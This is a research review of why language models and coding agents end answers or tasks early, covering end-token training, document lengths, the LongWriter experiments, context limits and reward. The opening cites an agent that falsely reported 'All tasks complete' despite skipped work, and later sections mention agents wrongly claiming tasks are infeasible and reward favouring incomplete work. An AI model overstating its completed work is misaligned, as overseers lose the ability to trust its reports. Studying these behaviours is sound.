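# Whether language models learn to stop early from reward or inherit it from training text and context limits

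## Early stopping and its possible sources

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write text piece by piece, and in ordinary use the model itself determines when an answer is long enough or a job is finished. Sometimes it stops before the work is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to change a database so that newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables would all carry the same indexes, the lookup structures that make searches fast. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code returned early for any table whose primary or foreign key already spanned several columns, before reaching the step that handled indexes. Of the 235 claims in the study that overstated success, the largest group, 110, overstated how complete the work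 was.

Early stopping may come from the lengths of the human documents a model learned from, short examples in its later training, the limit on how much text it can process at once, or rewards that favored stopping. These possible causes call for different fixes, so it is useful in practice to tell them apart.

### What counts as an early stop

An early stop occurs when a model ends its answer or task on its own, with required work remaining and room to continue. This differs from early stopping in machine-learning textbooks, which means halting a training run before the model overfits its data.

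A forced stop happens when a token, turn or time limit cuts the run off. (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which models read and write.) *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the labels that the company's software attaches to each response. The label "end_turn" marks an ending that the model produced, "max_tokens" marks a response that ran into the developer's length limit, and "model_context_window_exceeded" marks one that filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once. These labels are enough to separate forced stops from the model's own. They would not reveal the missing indexes, because "end_turn" can mark either a finished answer or an abandoned one, so somebody still has to check the work.

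A correct short answer, such as one word naming the capital of France, is not an early stop because no required work remains. A refusal is not one either, because it declines the request instead of presenting partial work as complete. Claims that a task is impossible are harder to classify. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 very large programming projects and found that "self-reported infeasibility" and premature termination were among the frequent failures. Each project had a working solution written by a human, so the work was possible, and an agent that gave up with hours left had stopped early.

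A count of early stops should include only cases where the model had room to continue. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks, the model declared itself done in 279 of 480 episodes and ran out of interaction budget in the other 201. Only 41 of the 279 declarations came with full physical success. The others were not all early stops, because 41 declarations (the same number by coincidence) came on the last permitted decision, when the model had no room left.

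Forced stops also hide the agent's own judgment about when to stop. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot control, points out that when a run hits its limit, we can't tell whether the agent would have stopped one step later or worked on for hours.

### How an answer ends and how a task ends

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the end-of-sequence token, which ends its output. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, describes the response as "essentially complete" once this token appears. The model predicts this token the same way it predicts any other, and a standard model has no separate part that compares the answer with the request before the text ends.

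*A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2022) gives an example with two training texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." A model that fits these data perfectly ends after "boy" half of the time. If it continues, the probability of ending has to fall to almost nothing and stay there until "girl". The probability of ending therefore peaks where texts of that kind tend to end, rather than rising steadily with length. In the record of a programming job, a passing test or a tidy summary is presumably such a place.

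An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns. It needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and decides when a run is over. In the harness that Anthropic distributes to developers, the model receives a prompt and asks for tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness carries them out and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model sends a message without a tool call. Anthropic's own example is a request to fix failing tests:

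- On the first turn the model runs the tests and gets three failures.
- On the second it reads the two relevant files.
- On the third it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass.
- On the fourth it writes a sentence saying so and calls no tool, which ends the run.

The harness ends the run when a message has no tool call, whatever the text says. A model that writes a progress summary halfway through a long job, without attaching a tool call, therefore ends the job. With a limit of two turns, the harness would have stopped the same run before the edit. Other harnesses require an explicit submit action. In *CodeActionBench*, the agent ends the episode by calling a function named "done" with a report and a claim about success.

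### The stopping probability

The stopping probability is the chance that the model ends at a given token or turn, given that it has not ended before. Statisticians call such a quantity a hazard. Write h(k) for the stopping probability at step k. The chance S(n) that a run reaches step n is the product of the chances of not stopping at each earlier step:

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n − 1))

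If a model has a 2% chance of stopping at each turn, about 13% of runs will get through a task that needs 100 turns (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). At 0.5% per turn, about 61% will. Half of the runs will have stopped after about 34 turns at the 2% rate, and after about 138 turns at the 0.5% rate. Someone watching a handful of turns would hardly notice the difference between these rates, but it determines whether most long runs finish. For half of all runs to get through 1,000 turns, the stopping probability would have to be about 0.07% per turn.

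Nothing in the formula requires the stopping probability to be constant, and in practice it isn't. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, measured it for eight older models in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps the model could take one point and end the episode, or wait and collect two points at the end. Of 84,540 runs, 17.6% ended with the smaller payoff. The initial rate was 6.2%, which leaves an average of roughly 0.7% for each later step. (The rules allowed taking the point, so these are not early stops in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same.)

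The stopping probability measured across many tasks can fall over time even if no single run becomes more persistent. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents face a constant risk of failure for each minute that a task would take a human, but later analyses of the same kind of data found a declining risk. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across tasks cannot show how risk changes within one. The same objection applies to stopping. Suppose half of the tasks have a constant stopping probability of 2% per turn and the other half 0.5%. The pooled probability starts at 1.25% and drops to about 0.77% after 100 turns, only because most runs on the 2% tasks have already ended.

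Early stopping can leave a lot of work undone, though how much depends on the setting. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 65.6% of the runs itself, at a median of 32% of the budget.

### What each stage of training could teach

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers commonly join the documents into one stream with an end-of-text token between them, as *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) does with a collection of web pages. The model is therefore trained to predict where documents end. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

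In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example requests and answers. The examples also show where answers end. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) isolates the effect of learning from these endings in a model that writes chest X-ray reports. When training left the end token out of the learning signal, the model gave little probability to stopping near where the reference report ended. When training included it, that probability peaked sharply there. Giving the end token extra weight reduced overlong reports but could also make reports too short.

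In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying an example answer. Each attempt gets a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An ending becomes more common if attempts that ended that way scored well, whether because the work was good or because the scoring missed a gap in the work.

### Four explanations

The oldest candidate source of early stopping is the length of documents in the pretraining text. Few documents written by people are as long as the record of an agent's day of work. A model that has learned how often texts end at a given point may end its own output at similar rates. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a version of this in a simplified setting. A share p of the training examples are full worked solutions, and the rest are bare answers. After training,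 the model writes out the full solution with a probability close to p. If the model always picks the most likely token, a small change in p can switch it between stopping and continuing. The bare answer matches the first step of the worked solution half of the time, so after that step, ending has weight (1 − p)/2 and continuing has weight p. When p is below one third, the model ends after a single token. The proof can't settle whether a model treats a long programming job as the kind of text that ends early.

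Instruction tuning could have the same effect with far fewer examples. If the example answers were short, the model learned that good answers are short. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, reviews related work. Newman and colleagues found in 2020 that a small model trained on nested brackets without an end token could handle sequences up to ten times longer than its training examples. They suspected that the end token leads a model to track length implicitly. Tuning can also make models stop too late. Yue and colleagues found in 2024 that models tuned on long captions often kept going after they had covered everything in the picture.

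Context limits might contribute to early stopping during training or during use. In training, a document or an attempt at a task has to fit in the window unless developers arrange otherwise, so the model gets no practice at work that continues past it. In use, a harness can handle a full window in two ways. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the same session can continue. A context reset starts a new session with an empty window and a written handoff from the previous one. Anthropic's engineers have seen some models wrap up before either was necessary. This is informally called context anxiety, in which a model cuts work short because it believes it is running out of tokens.

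The remaining explanation is reward. The most obvious way reward could teach a model to stop early is through a length penalty, which lowers the reward as the output grows longer. Reward can also have this effect less directly. If an attempt that hits the turn limit scores zero, submitting a partial result just before the limit scores higher. If the grader checks only some of the requirements, work on the others doesn't raise the score and may lower it. Reward can also change habits learned in earlier stages of training, so the four explanations are compatible.

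### Source and trigger

Training gives a model its tendency to stop early, while the prompt, the harness or the state of the work triggers that tendency in a given run. A developer can often change the trigger without changing the model.

Context anxiety shows why the trigger for early stopping can differ from its source. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model left tasks incomplete when it took its context window to be nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition restored normal behaviour by enabling a one-million-token window but capping use at 200,000. The model was the same throughout, so the change acted on the trigger. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the premature endings stopped when Anthropic ran a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in the same harness. A limited window alone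 therefore can't explain them, and something about the older model must also contribute. Reward may have taught Sonnet 4.5 to finish before the window filled, with signs of a filling window then triggering the habit. In that case, reward would be the source and the context limit the trigger. The two observations are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

Other triggers are even less related to the task. In *Stop reasons and fallback*, Anthropic warns developers against adding their own text after every tool result, because the model may pick up the pattern and end its turn with an empty reply. A stated budget can also change when a model stops. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a source that kept failing. When the researchers doubled the budget stated in the prompt, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth, but succeeded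 no more often.

Finding a source of early stopping requires a comparison that holds the run fixed and varies the training. Researchers can do this with checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Records of finished runs rarely allow this comparison, even when they show a regular pattern. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), where coding agents wrote programs to play games, the sessions that never solved the task tended to end after an amount of transcript that differed from model to model, though nobody had told the agents to stop there. The paper calls this amount an "effective transcript budget" and uses it to describe and predict endings, without making a claim about the mechanism behind them.

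## Early endings in models trained only to predict text

Reward cannot explain early endings in a model trained without it. The clearest cases come from machine translation. The systems studied learned only by predicting human-written translations token by token, yet many of them gave a higher probability to ending before the first word than to any actual translation.

### The empty translation

A translation model scores a possible translation by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens, including the end-of-sequence token. These logarithms are negative, so every added token lowers the score. In principle a system should output the highest-scoring translation, but there are too many candidates to check, so it uses a shortcut. Greedy search takes the most likely token at each step. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step, such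 as ten.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search method that is guaranteed to find a translation model's highest-scoring output, though it is too slow for practical use. The method starts with the score of the translation that beam search returned. It then extends other translations token by token and drops each one once its score falls below that of the best complete translation found so far, because adding tokens can only lower the score.

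Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the highest-scoring translation of each of the 2,169 sentences in the WMT15 English-German test set, a standard collection of news text. For 51.8% of the sentences, that translation was empty, just an end token. Greedy search and beam search with a width of ten never returned an empty translation, but they missed the highest-scoring output for 73.6% and 57.7% of sentences, respectively, including every sentence for which it was empty. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the highest-scoring output was almost always empty. Three other systems had empty highest-scoring outputs for 25.8% to 47.7% of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the highest-scoring outputs were 30% to 50% of the source's length, which shows that the bias was toward short outputs in general.

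*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) illustrates the mechanism with a single sentence. The correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", and the empty output has a log-probability of -10.1, or about 1 in 24,000 if the logarithms are natural. A full translation outscores the empty output only if its total stays above -10.1, and the correct one has already dropped below that by the third step. For a translation of 20 tokens to stay above -10.1, its tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) above 60%. At 100 tokens, the average has to exceed 90%. Few long translations have an average that high, because there are usually several good ways to word a sentence and the probability is split between them.

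Greedy search avoids the problem because it discards the empty output at the first step, where the empty output ranked only 622nd. A wide enough beam keeps it as a candidate. With a beam of 1,000, Murray and Chiang's Russian-English system returned nothing for 37.3% of sentences, and its total output was less than a third of the correct length. Adding a fixed bonus for each word brought the length back to about normal.

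### Why the end token gets any probability there

The puzzle is why the model gives an immediate ending even 1 chance in 24,000. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every pair with an empty side from their English-German training data, and about half of the best outputs they found for 200 test sentences were still empty. (They used a beam of 512 instead of exact search.)

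They traced part of this to label smoothing, a common training technique that discourages overconfidence by setting the target for the correct token at, say, 90% instead of 100% and spreading the remainder over the rest of the vocabulary. Without label smoothing, the German-English model gave human translations an average log-probability of -0.40 per token, so a 20-word translation scored about -8.0, higher than the empty output at -8.94. With it, the same translation scored about -10.2, lower than the empty output at -9.41. Label smoothing made the empty output slightly less likely too, but it reduced the full translation's score more.

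Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) showed in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* that label smoothing can make a model score an empty translation above a long one. With 10% smoothing and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a perfectly trained model gives no token much more than a 90% probability, and it gives the end token a probability of at least 0.1/32,000 at every position. Multiplying 0.9 by itself 121 times gives a smaller number than that, so every translation longer than 121 tokens must score below the empty one, whatever the source sentence. Smoothing thus acts like a length penalty, though the training contains no reward.

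Smoothing isn't the main cause, however. Shi and colleagues found that 43% of the highest-scoring German-English outputs were empty even without it, against 52.5% with it. Using the same end token for sentences of every length had a larger effect. The model has to make that token very likely after the last word and almost impossible before the first, and it ends up giving the token some probability in places where no training sentence ended. When they gave each sentence length its own end token, empty outputs fell to 2.5% for German-English and 2% for English-German.

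They also changed the training text, keeping only the pairs with the more common translation lengths for each source length. Keeping the most common 75% of lengths cut empty outputs from 42.5% to 20%, and keeping the most common 50% cut them to 1%. This is some of the most direct evidence that the spread of lengths in training text can change the probability of stopping. Other factors also matter. A Japanese-Chinese model had nearly the same uncertainty about length as the model trained on the most common 75%, yet only 2% of its best outputs were empty.

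### Sampling instead of searching

Chat models today usually sample their output rather than search for the highest-scoring one. They draw each token at random according to its probability, often after discarding the least likely candidates. An output with a probability of 1 in 24,000 therefore appears about once in 24,000 attempts, if at all. This makes the empty translation evidence about the probabilities a model learns, not about what users see.

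When a model's most likely output is empty, that may not be a mistake. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, compares it to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although the number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time. Similarly, an empty output can be the most likely single output of a model that nearly always writes a full answer. Training data can also contain empty outputs. In Europarl, a collection of translated parliamentary proceedings, about 0.39% of 1.9 million German-English pairs match a German text with an empty English one. A model that learned such data perfectly would sometimes have an empty output as its most likely one. This can't fully explain the empty outputs of the models that Shi and colleagues trained on filtered data, although Yoshida points out that filters miss translations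 that break off after a word or two, and a model could reasonably generalize from those.

Yoshida also ran exact search on a general language model, LLaMA-7B, and on two versions with instruction tuning, using 1,000 requests:

| Model | Training | Best output empty | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Pretraining only | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca-7B | Instruction tuning added | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
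| Guanaco-7B | Instruction tuning added | 7.7% | 2.5 in 1,000,000 |

In this comparison, the base model, LLaMA, had the strongest tendency to end immediately, and instruction tuning weakened it. The comparison slightly disadvantages LLaMA because the requests were in a format made for Alpaca. Yoshida notes that ending immediately may be correct for the web text LLaMA was trained on.

Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping wrongly at each token would end 63% of outputs within 10,000 tokens. But the figures in the table apply only to the first token, and a sampler that discards unlikely tokens would prevent these early endings.

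### Document lengths and packing

Large language models learn from documents of different lengths, but training hardware works best with sequences of equal length. Developers therefore usually join the documents and cut the result into sequences that exactly fill the context window, as *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains. In the paper's illustration, the window holds 8 tokens and five documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. The cuts split three of the documents, including two that would have fit whole in a window.

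Cutting a document leaves no end token at the cut, so it doesn't teach the model to stop when the window is full, but it hides how long the document was. The 14-token document in the illustration becomes a piece of 8 tokens and a piece of 6, and the end token follows the second piece, after only six of the document's tokens in that training sequence. The last page of a book can likewise reach the model as a short text that starts in the middle and soon ends. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, give the usual sequence length as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and note that models in effect learn to accept text that starts anywhere in a document. When a model is trained with a 2,048-token window, no ending in its training sequences has more than 2,047 tokens before it. It is unclear whether this makes the model more or less likely to stop in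 a long output, because training provides no direct evidence either way.

Ding and colleagues found that most documents have fewer than 2,048 tokens in both RefinedWeb, a large filtered collection of web pages, and the Stack, a collection of computer code. RefinedWeb has roughly a billion documents and, by the count in *Dataset Decomposition* (2024), about 525 billion tokens, or about 500 tokens per document on average.

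Counting tokens instead of documents gives a different picture. *Dataset Decomposition* splits each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, so that a document of 1,536 tokens becomes one piece of 1,024 and one of 512. In a training mix that followed the natural lengths of RefinedWeb, the tokens fell into pieces as follows:

| Length of piece (tokens) | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
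|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 3% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 22% | 18% | 14% | 9% |

A piece can't be longer than the document it came from, so at least 41% of the tokens belonged to documents of 2,048 tokens or more. Most endings come from short documents, although much of the text without an ending comes from long ones.

An average of 500 tokens per document means one ending per 500 tokens. A model that stopped at random at that rate would reach 10,000 tokens about twice in a billion attempts. Models that write long answers don't work this way, so the kind of document a long programming session resembles is what matters. *ModernELECTRA* (2026), which describes a trillion-token English training collection for a model that classifies text, lists its naturally long documents as mainly legal text, full papers, PDFs and books. None of these looks much like the record of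 an agent running tests and editing files.

### Training without the end token

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), Newman, Hewitt and colleagues trained pairs of small models on the same examples, but only one model in each pair saw an end token after each example. They then tested both models on sequences longer than the training examples. To compare what the models could write, regardless of when they stopped, they blocked the end token during testing and cut each output at the best length.

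Their simplest task was closing the nested brackets mentioned earlier. At ten times the training length, models trained with the end token scored 0.60 to 0.68 out of 1, and models trained without it scored 0.86 to 0.98. Another task was to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into a series of actions. The researchers trained a transformer, the design behind current language models, on examples of up to 36 actions and tested it on longer ones. It got none of them right when it could end its own output, but all of them right when it was forced to continue to the correct length. The model could do the task but stopped too soon, and its training had involved no reward.

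Training with the end token also affected the models' hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it goes through a sequence. In the bracket task, the states of models trained with the end token spread out according to position in the sequence, although position has no bearing on which bracket to close. Past the longest training length, the states moved outside the range they had covered in training, and accuracy fell. In the command task, the states got stuck once the end token had become the most likely choice. Newman and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the end token makes a model track length in a way that doesn't carry over to longer sequences.

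Results on their third task, German-English translation, were less clear. Removing the end token from training gave no consistent gain, perhaps because ordinary language contains other cues to length. Premature endings also explained only a small part of the poor performance on longer sentences. A transformer trained on sentences of up to 10 tokens scored 24.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, for sentences within that length, but 1.3 for longer ones. Choosing the best stopping point raised the score for longer sentences only to 4.9.

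All of these models were tiny by current standards, and their training examples had a strict maximum length, which web text does not. More recently, *The Devil is in the EOS* studied three stronger models that caption images. They could write long text before they were trained on short captions, after which their captions shrank to about ten words. Further training that only lowered the probability of the end token made the captions two to four times as long. The longer captions covered more of what was in the pictures but also mentioned more things that weren't there. The next section describes the LongWriter experiment, which tests for a similar effect in instruction tuning.

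### Do old endings survive new training?

Habits from pretraining can explain early stops in a finished product only if they survive later training. Yoshida describes a possible case in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained further on five-sentence stories and then had to write the fifth sentence from the first four. For 28.71% of 1,571 stories, its highest-scoring continuation was empty, although every training story had a fifth sentence. The empty continuation had a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. Yoshida suggests that the new training had not fully overwritten what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

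That reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Every story in the new data ended with the same token, so even a model without pretraining could have learned to give that token some probability one sentence too early, which could produce the same result. Training the same network from scratch on the stories would show whether the empty continuations depend on pretraining.

### Stories that reach a conclusion

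Models may stop because their text has reached something that resembles the conclusion of a human story or report. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) states, without measuring the effect, that training data contains many complete answers that close with summaries or concluding phrases, so the end token's probability comes to rival that of other tokens as such phrases become likely.

In the bracket task, one of the older experiments, a sequence can end only when every bracket is closed. Newman and colleagues could tell from a model's hidden states whether a sequence can end, with perfect accuracy at familiar lengths and at least 90% on much longer sequences. This was true even of models that had never seen an end token. A model can evidently represent whether a structure is complete separately from how long it is.

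Yoshida fixed the length of a model's translation of a Chinese headline about bomb blasts that killed four people at Thai tourist spots. At most lengths, the output was a proper sentence that left out part of the source. When the search allowed exactly six tokens, including the end token, the best-scoring output was "Four people were killed." With eight tokens it was "In Thailand, four people died." The output mentioned the bomb only at ten tokens. An agent's tidy progress report halfway through a job is similarly finished in form but missing content. But because Yoshida chose the length, the example can't show that a finished form causes a model to stop. The conclusion account also can't explain every early ending, because the empty translation contains no concluding phrase.

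The claim has two parts. One is that an end token becomes likely after a concluding paragraph, which is easy to believe. The other is that a model writes the concluding paragraph too early because human documents tend to conclude at about that point, which is harder to believe. Researchers could test the first part by adding or removing a closing summary in an unfinished piece of work and measuring the end token's probability in a base model. For the second, they would also have to measure how likely the model is to start such a summary at different lengths while the work stays equally unfinished.

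### The winter-break guess

In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some guessed that it had learned from human writing that people work less in December. OpenAI replied that the change was not intentional and that it was looking into a fix, as Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the guess by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. The answers averaged 4,298 in length for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, showed that the probability of chance alone producing so large a gap was below 0.00000023. That result implies that the lengths within each month varied by about 630 either way, three times the gap between the months.

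DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported that Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected to the t-test because it assumes a normal distribution, which the lengths did not have. This probably matters little with 477 answers on each side. It is more damaging that Arawjo could not reproduce the result. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reported this, along with the remark that users would not notice so small a difference. CIO Dive also mentioned users who had trouble reproducing the result.

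Even a reliable result would have been weak evidence about early stopping, because the reported test compared program lengths and did not check for missing work. A program that is 5% shorter may be just as complete. GPT-4 Turbo had also gone through extensive training after pretraining, so a seasonal effect could have come from that later training.

### Measurements in base models

Yoshida's 2023 work on LLaMA-7B is the only one of these experiments that used a sizable general-purpose base model. It measured the probability of ending at the first token of an answer. A similar test for early stopping would track a current base model's stopping probability through a long, unfinished piece of work and check whether it rises near the lengths at which similar human documents end. It would also have to separate length from content, because a long document usually contains more signs of being finished.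 Neither the translation experiments nor the length counts for web text and code provide this measurement. They show that prediction alone can produce early endings, but they do not show how much of that tendency remains after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

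## The 2,000-word ceiling and the length of instruction-tuning examples

Instruction tuning can make a model stop far sooner than its pretraining would suggest. In 2024, leading chat models could read more than 100,000 tokens at once, but a user who asked for a 10,000-word article got about 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang et al., 2024), the clearest test of this effect, traced the ceiling to the length of the example answers used in instruction tuning.

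### Asking for up to 30,000 words

Bai and colleagues wrote eight requests, four in English and four in Chinese, for texts such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. They asked for each text at 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words and gave the 48 prompts to four commercial and four openly available models. Output levelled off at around 2,000 words for all eight models. Average length fell when the prompts asked for more than 10,000 words, because the models refused more often.

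Apart from the refusals, the models stopped early without being cut off. The researchers set each model's token limit to its maximum and confirmed that no output reached it. Still, the maximum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, so none of them could have finished a 10,000-word article in one response. GPT-4o mini is a clearer case of early stopping because its limit was 16,384 tokens. In a second test, 27 requests asked for at least 4,000 words, and 8,000 on average, but GPT-4o mini's responses to them averaged 1,631 words.

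### Removing the long answers

To find the cause, Bai and colleagues took the base model GLM-4-9B and 180,000 example answers used to instruction-tune its chat version. They made three training sets from these answers, each excluding answers above a different length, and tuned the base model separately on each set.

| Longest answer kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output after tuning |
|---|---|---|
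| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The second and third sets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, about 3,400 answers, yet the longest output doubled. The amount of training data can't explain the doubling. The first set is harder to interpret, since dropping 28% of the examples may also have removed whole kinds of task.

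The stopping probability may explain why a small number of examples can matter. Suppose that half of the answers in a training set end at 400 words and the other half at 1,500. A model that fits this data learns a 50% chance of stopping at 400 words. If a developer removes every answer above 500 words, the model learns to stop at 400 every time, because no remaining example continues past that point. Bai and colleagues measured output lengths, not stopping probabilities, so this is a likely mechanism rather than a finding.

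The experiment is strong evidence that the length of pretraining texts did not set the ceiling on output length. All three models were tuned from the same base model, which was pretrained on much longer texts and had a context window of 128,000 tokens, yet the longest output tripled between runs. Some of the base model's tendencies about when to end a text may survive tuning, but they did not set the ceiling here.

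### Adding long answers

Bai and colleagues then tried the reverse and added 6,000 long answers to the full set. They used GPT-4o to write the answers. Because it had the same ceiling, they had it first outline each answer with a word count for every paragraph, then write one paragraph at a time with the earlier paragraphs in its prompt. GPT-4o reached about 20,000 words this way, so it could continue a long text when each request was for a short piece.

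Most of the new answers were 2,000 to 10,000 words long. After tuning on the enlarged set, GLM-4-9B and a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, could write 10,000 to 20,000 words in a single response. On the 27 longest requests, the tuned GLM model averaged 7,528 words, compared with 1,156 for GLM's ordinary chat version. On requests for under 500 words, the two averaged 326 and 317, so tuning had not simply made all of the model's answers longer.

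The original 180,000 examples already included about 180 answers above 2,000 words, but those were too few. A model tuned on the original set alone got a length score of zero on the longest requests, which means that its answers were less than a third as long as requested. (The score runs from 0 to 100, with 100 for an exact match.)

Later work needed much less data. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that 70.9% of the 6,000 requests did not state a length, and that many of the others had answers far from the stated length. Only 666 examples passed both checks. Four rounds of training on those alone raised the length score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, from 48.9 to 70.4. Training on all 6,000, mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples, raised it only to 52.8. The gains seem to depend on whether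 the examples link the length of the answer to the request.

Long training examples are not enough on their own to lengthen a model's output, even when they are far longer than the ceiling. In *LongWriter*, Bai and colleagues took 6,000 texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words from pretraining collections and had a model write a matching request for each. Tuning on these pairs did not lengthen the output, which the researchers blamed on messy web text and requests unlike those of real users. *Language models can self-lengthen to generate long texts* (Quan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach with better texts and added length requirements to the requests. On the paper's own test, the length score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose from 3.4 to 58.3. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the score reached only 18.5, and the model often repeated itself.

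Quan and colleagues also showed that a model can raise its own ceiling without a stronger model to imitate. One copy of the model wrote an answer, and a second copy expanded it, starting with the first half. Training both copies on the results roughly doubled the output length each round, from about 1,000 words to about 8,000 after three rounds. Before expanding the second half, the researchers cut the last third of the expanded first half so that the text would not end abruptly. This precaution fits the idea that concluding passages make a model more likely to stop, although the researchers did not test its effect separately.

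Preventing a model from stopping worked less well. When Quan and colleagues set a high minimum length and tried many random sampling settings, human ratings fell sharply beyond 2,000 words, even though the raters saw only the best 1% of outputs. Some of the settings were extreme, which may account for part of the drop. But the ceiling may reflect both a tendency to stop and too little training in how to continue well.

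### Output length since 2024

Progress on the ceiling has been uneven. Alibaba built the self-lengthening method into its Qwen2.5 models. In *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), most of the 16 models tested, with the exceptions of Qwen-Max and LongWriter, still produced at most about 3,000 tokens although they were allowed 16,000. However, many of the 1,239 requests did not call for more than 3,000.

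*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with requests for up to 500 chapters and 100,000 words. When asked for 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Length also varied widely across repeated attempts at the same request, and for the Llama-based LongWriter model the standard deviation reached 103% of the mean. Training on long examples had raised that model's ceiling without making its length reliable. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the newest ones.

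*LARFT* (2026) instead proposes that models lack an internal sense of length. This could explain the variation between attempts, but not why the same base model stopped at 600, 900 or 1,800 words depending on which examples it was trained on.

Reward can also lengthen writing. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, without long example answers. For each request, another model estimated a suitable range of lengths, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer within the range earned the full length reward, and a shorter one earned its length divided by the lower bound, so a 1,350-word essay earned half. Answers above the range also lost reward. Separate rewards covered quality and format, with a penalty for repetition because a model could otherwise reach the target length by repeating nearly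 the same paragraph.

The resulting model beat versions tuned on long examples, with a rating of 1,221 against 964 based on head-to-head comparisons. These ratings cover writing as a whole, so they don't separate out the effect of length. Wu and colleagues also continued the base model's pretraining on 30 billion tokens of text, mainly books, reports and academic papers. Reinforcement learning then started from a higher length reward and ended at a rating of 1,447. Pretraining text may therefore influence length when no example answers override it. The evidence is mixed, though, because about 1% of the added text came from a model that had already gone through the reinforcement learning.

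### From essays to agent sessions

*LongWriter* is limited evidence about agents. The filtering experiment used one model family and only writing tasks. A 2,000-word history of Rome can still cover the whole subject in less detail, but an agent that quits leaves steps undone. An agent's session also consists of many short messages rather than a single long one, so a ceiling on message length doesn't directly limit the number of turns.

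The closest equivalent for agents comes from Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 59,407 completed sessions in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked at a command line. The sessions were cut off after about 4,000 tokens for one version, and after about 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 for the others. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks.

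| Sessions cut at (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Successful attempts that recovered from an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
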